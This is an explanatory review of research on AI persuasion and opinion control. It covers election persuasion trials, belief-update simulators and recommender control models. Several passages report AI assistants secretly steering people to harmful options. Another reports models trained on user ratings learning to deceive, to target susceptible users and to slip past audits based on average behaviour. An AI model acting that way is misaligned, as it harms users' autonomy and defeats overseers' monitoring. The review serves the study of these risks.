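Opinions about well-known candidates can be harder to move. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in three national elections. In the United States in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the effects were about 10 points. Americans may have had more settled views of their candidates,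 which would act like the heavy prior in Zhu's teaching problem.

In *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an AI assistant to help with invented financial and emotional decisions. Some of the assistants secretly promoted a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, about 60% of the people with a manipulative assistant shifted towards harmful options, compared with about 36% of those with a neutral one. Giving the manipulative assistant a set of established psychological tactics made little further difference.

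Warnings have had mixed results. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports trials in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Among people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points. The warning weakened the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the uncertainty ranges from weakening it by 6.1 points to strengthening it by 2.5, so the warning may still have been moderately protective. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warning people before the conversation did help. The two trials differed in topic and wording, and people who have been warned about a source may still be unable to rebut the facts it presents.

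In the conspiracy trials, forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned argument sharply reduced its persuasive effect. Telling it to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims by a third, but did not detectably weaken the effect. Beyond some point, which may depend on the topic, more claims may add little to persuasion.

### Tracing a belief through a conversation

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after every message from the AI, because measuring an opinion only before and after a conversation does not show how each message changed it. In most of their experiments, GPT-5 argued against the participant's initial view for four turns, with a limit of ten minutes.

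When the researchers sorted 84 of these records into two groups, one group had barely moved, by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other had moved by 0.44, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The overall average, about 0.23, describes neither group. The sorting method always produces as many groups as the researchers request, so this result does not prove that there are two kinds of people.

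Moore and colleagues then built a simulated listener with an explicit update rule. It stores a network of probabilities for the claim under discussion and a few related beliefs. For example, the claim that social media make people stupid is linked to the belief that short videos reduce attention span. The listener processes each message in three steps.

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It scores each one for its style, its relevance to each belief and how far it supports the persuader's side.
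2. The simulator updates the probabilities.
3. A language model writes the listener's reply, based on the new probabilities.

The second step uses these equations:

f = (φ/3) × r

u = 2(p − 0.5)

odds multiplier = 1 + f × u, if u is positive

odds multiplier = 1 / (1 + f × |u|), if u is negative

Here r is how relevant the argument is to a belief and p is how strongly it supports the persuader's side, both between 0 and 1. The number φ measures how strongly the argument's style affects this listener, since some simulated listeners respond to logic and others to emotion or authority.

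For a fully relevant argument with f = 1 and p = 0.9, u is 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.8, so a belief at 50% rises to 64%. An argument about a related belief has a smaller effect on the main claim. If the main claim is 80% likely when the related belief is true and 20% likely when it is false, raising the related belief from 50% to 64% raises the main claim from 50% to only 59%.

Under this rule, if f is never above 1, an argument aimed at a single belief can at most double that belief's odds. Raising a belief from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, so it takes at least seven such arguments. The equations also don't discount repetition, so if the language model scores a repeated argument as highly as the original, the simulated listener counts it as new evidence, like de Clippel and Zhang's receivers with correlation neglect.

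Some beliefs are hard to move even in the simulation. Moore and colleagues looked for a related belief that could shift the main one by 0.1 towards the other side of the scale. In 13% of 2,700 starting positions, either no related belief shifted the main belief that way or the effort needed exceeded a very high cut-off.

### How well the belief model predicts people

Moore and colleagues tested the simulator on particular people using 84 conversations about the social media claim. They gave it each person's initial beliefs, ran a new conversation, and compared the simulated final beliefs and belief changes with the person's actual ones. As a baseline, they predicted each person's result from the results of other people who had started with similar beliefs.

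| Predictor | Average error (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Simulator with the update rule | 0.143 |
| Language model told about the belief network | 0.145 |
| Plain language model playing a listener | 0.145 |
| Other people with similar initial beliefs | 0.151 |

The simulator performed best, but the differences are tiny, and Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal. An error of 0.14 is large when about half of the people hardly change their beliefs. Adding a predictor that assumes no change would provide a useful comparison. The evidence that the rule describes real belief change is much weaker than the evidence for reward-learning models of choice, which researchers have tested on hundreds of thousands of decisions.

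The rule did clearly better on a test with a trivial persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". The simulator moved less in response to this persuader than to GPT-5, while the language models playing listeners moved more. Repetition alone moved one of them from 3% to 92% on a claim about internet censorship. An optimizer trained on such a listener could learn to repeat itself and then fail with people. Dezfouli and colleagues described the same danger with their own learner model. Moore and colleagues have not yet tested whether a persuader trained on their simulator does better with real people.

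### Recommenders as control systems

A chatbot in these trials has a few minutes to persuade someone, whereas a recommendation system can influence the same person for years. Control theorists model this longer influence with equations like Zhu's, in which the state is the opinions of everyone in a network and the inputs are the recommendations.

Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, give each person an opinion x between −1 and 1, and the recommender tries to bring everyone to 1. A person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions around them and their response to the recommendation u:

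response = u × e^(−α(u − x)²)

The response shrinks as the recommendation gets further from the person's own opinion, and α sets how quickly.

Showing everyone the same strong message can shift opinion less than showing them a moderate one. With α = 4, a group that starts at 0 ends at 0.5 if the recommender always shows content at 0.5, but at only about 0.05 if it always shows content at 0.9, because people largely dismiss the stronger content. Content at 0.9 brings a group to 0.9 only if the group starts above about 0.55.

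A recommender that knows each person's opinion can avoid this by staying slightly ahead of it. The best recommendation is

u = x/2 + √(x²/4 + 1/(2α))

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With α = 4, someone at 0 should see content at 0.35, and someone at 0.5 should see content at 0.68. Grünter and colleagues proved that this policy brings everyone as close to 1 as desired from any starting opinions, and that no other policy gets there faster. Greedy choice is optimal here, unlike in Lessard and colleagues' problem, because moving an opinion closer to the target never makes a later step harder. If the recommender knows only a range for α, using the highest value still works but takes longer.

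This proof of reachability depends on a doubtful feature of the equation. When someone rejects a recommendation, their response is close to 0, which is also the neutral opinion. So if people give equal weight to others and to the recommender, a group at −1 that rejects a recommendation almost completely still moves to about −0.5 in one step. Real people who ignore an article presumably keep their opinion. Grünter and colleagues tested the policy only in simulations.

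In other models the recommender controls whom people hear from. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies a recommender that connects only users with similar opinions. Each user then moves to the average of the opinions they see, and the users end up either in agreement or in separate clusters. When opinions on a single topic range from 0 to 1 and the recommender connects users up to 0.4 apart, at most three clusters can form. Chen and colleagues also add planted accounts, which they train by reinforcement learning to lead users to a chosen opinion. Under the distance rule, a planted account cannot directly influence users more than 0.4 away, so it has to start near them and move gradually, much like Grünter and colleagues' recommender.

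### When rewarding engagement destabilizes opinions

A commercial recommender usually has no target opinion and tries to keep people engaged. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, work out when this goal pushes opinions to extremes. They measure engagement as the opinion multiplied by the recommendation, so strong content for a user with strong views on the same side counts the most. For one user and one topic, with 0 as the user's natural opinion, the recommender minimizes

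q x² − w x u + r u²

added up over time. Here q is the penalty for extreme opinions, w the reward for engagement and r the penalty for strong recommendations.

For any opinion x, the cheapest recommendation at that moment is u = wx/(2r), which leaves a cost of

(q − w²/(4r)) x²

If w² is less than 4qr, extreme opinions increase the recommender's net penalty, and Mariano and Frasca show that the optimal recommender keeps the system stable. If w² is greater, the net penalty falls as the opinion becomes more extreme. With q and r both at 1, the boundary is w = 2. Because w is squared, doubling the reward for engagement requires four times the penalty on extreme opinions to stay at the boundary. Crossing the boundary does not always cause instability, but they construct examples in which opinions grow without limit, and one in which no optimal policy exists.

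In their model, a recommender can reach any combination of opinions, a property engineers call controllability. This follows from the assumption that the recommender has a separate input of unlimited strength for every opinion, so it is not a finding about people. If recommendations had to stay between −1 and 1, an isolated user who starts at 0 and is drawn equally to that initial belief and to the recommendation could never have an opinion above 0.5.

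The recommender also has access to everyone's opinions and how they influence one another. A follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), presents recommenders that base each recommendation on only part of the network. A real platform would still have to estimate opinions from clicks and other incomplete signals.

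### Re-ranking a real feed

The optimizer has far less power in field experiments. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic actions, and moved them up or down in participants' feeds for ten days. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by about the same amount.

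The extension could only reorder posts, and it applied a fixed rule instead of adjusting to each user's current opinion. In Grünter and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a broadcast than to personal targeting. A step in the control models has no fixed length in days, so a change of two points in ten days neither supports nor contradicts them. The experiment shows that reordering posts is enough to affect feelings outside a laboratory.

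### Training on users' approval

A language model can learn to manipulate people without having a target belief to instil. In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn good ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users when this raised their ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize them and treated the others normally, so an audit based on average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

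These users were language models, and the test with the trivial persuader shows how far a simulated listener can differ from a person. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to search 1.5 million real conversations with the company's model Claude for cases in which the AI might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case, though rates were higher in personal areas such as relationships. Users rated potentially distorting conversations higher than others, so the incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated seems to exist in practice. The study judged the text of the conversations and did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

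### Why the effects are not ceilings

Each of these studies measures what one optimizer achieved, usually a standard model with written instructions and a few minutes of conversation, so none of them tests an upper bound on influence. The persuasion trials included no models released after the first half of 2026.

The results suggest that the averaging limit on persuasion, which would keep the average change over many issues near zero, offers people little protection. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trials, opinions on 707 issues moved towards the AI's side by about nine points on average. People therefore seem to make too little allowance for one-sided arguments. The comparison is loose, because support for a policy is not the same as the probability someone assigns to a fact. But in trials cited in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper, AI also persuaded people both to adopt conspiracy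 theories and to reject them.

There are good reasons to expect small effects in practice. Extra optimization has added little to the persuasiveness of the strongest models. Using personal information added 0.4 points, selecting replies added 0.6, and ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6. Most of the change in opinion fades within months. Outside a paid study, few people may want to discuss policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes, the typical length in the 2026 trials. If one adult in a hundred did so, a 13-point effect would move average opinion by 0.13 points. In the trials, no opponent answered the AI's arguments, whereas a real campaign has opponents who may use the same models.

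The opposing argument is that the small gains were measured in single conversations, which give an optimizer little time to learn about a person or use what it learns. Personal information may help more when the AI can try an argument, see the result and follow up a week later. Participants also had no existing relationship with the AI, while someone who consults the same assistant every day may come to trust it. No trial described here has combined long contact, personal information and a plan that adapts to the person's beliefs.

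Suppose each conversation moves someone 10 points on a 100-point scale and 40% of the change remains a month later. If the effects of monthly conversations simply added up, the total would level off at about 17 points just after each one. With daily conversations and the same rate of forgetting, the total would exceed 300 points, which is impossible, so the gains must shrink with repetition. Depending on how quickly they shrink, daily contact could achieve little more than one conversation or move someone most of the way to the target. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns collected in several waves, records persuasion session by session and could help researchers estimate that rate.
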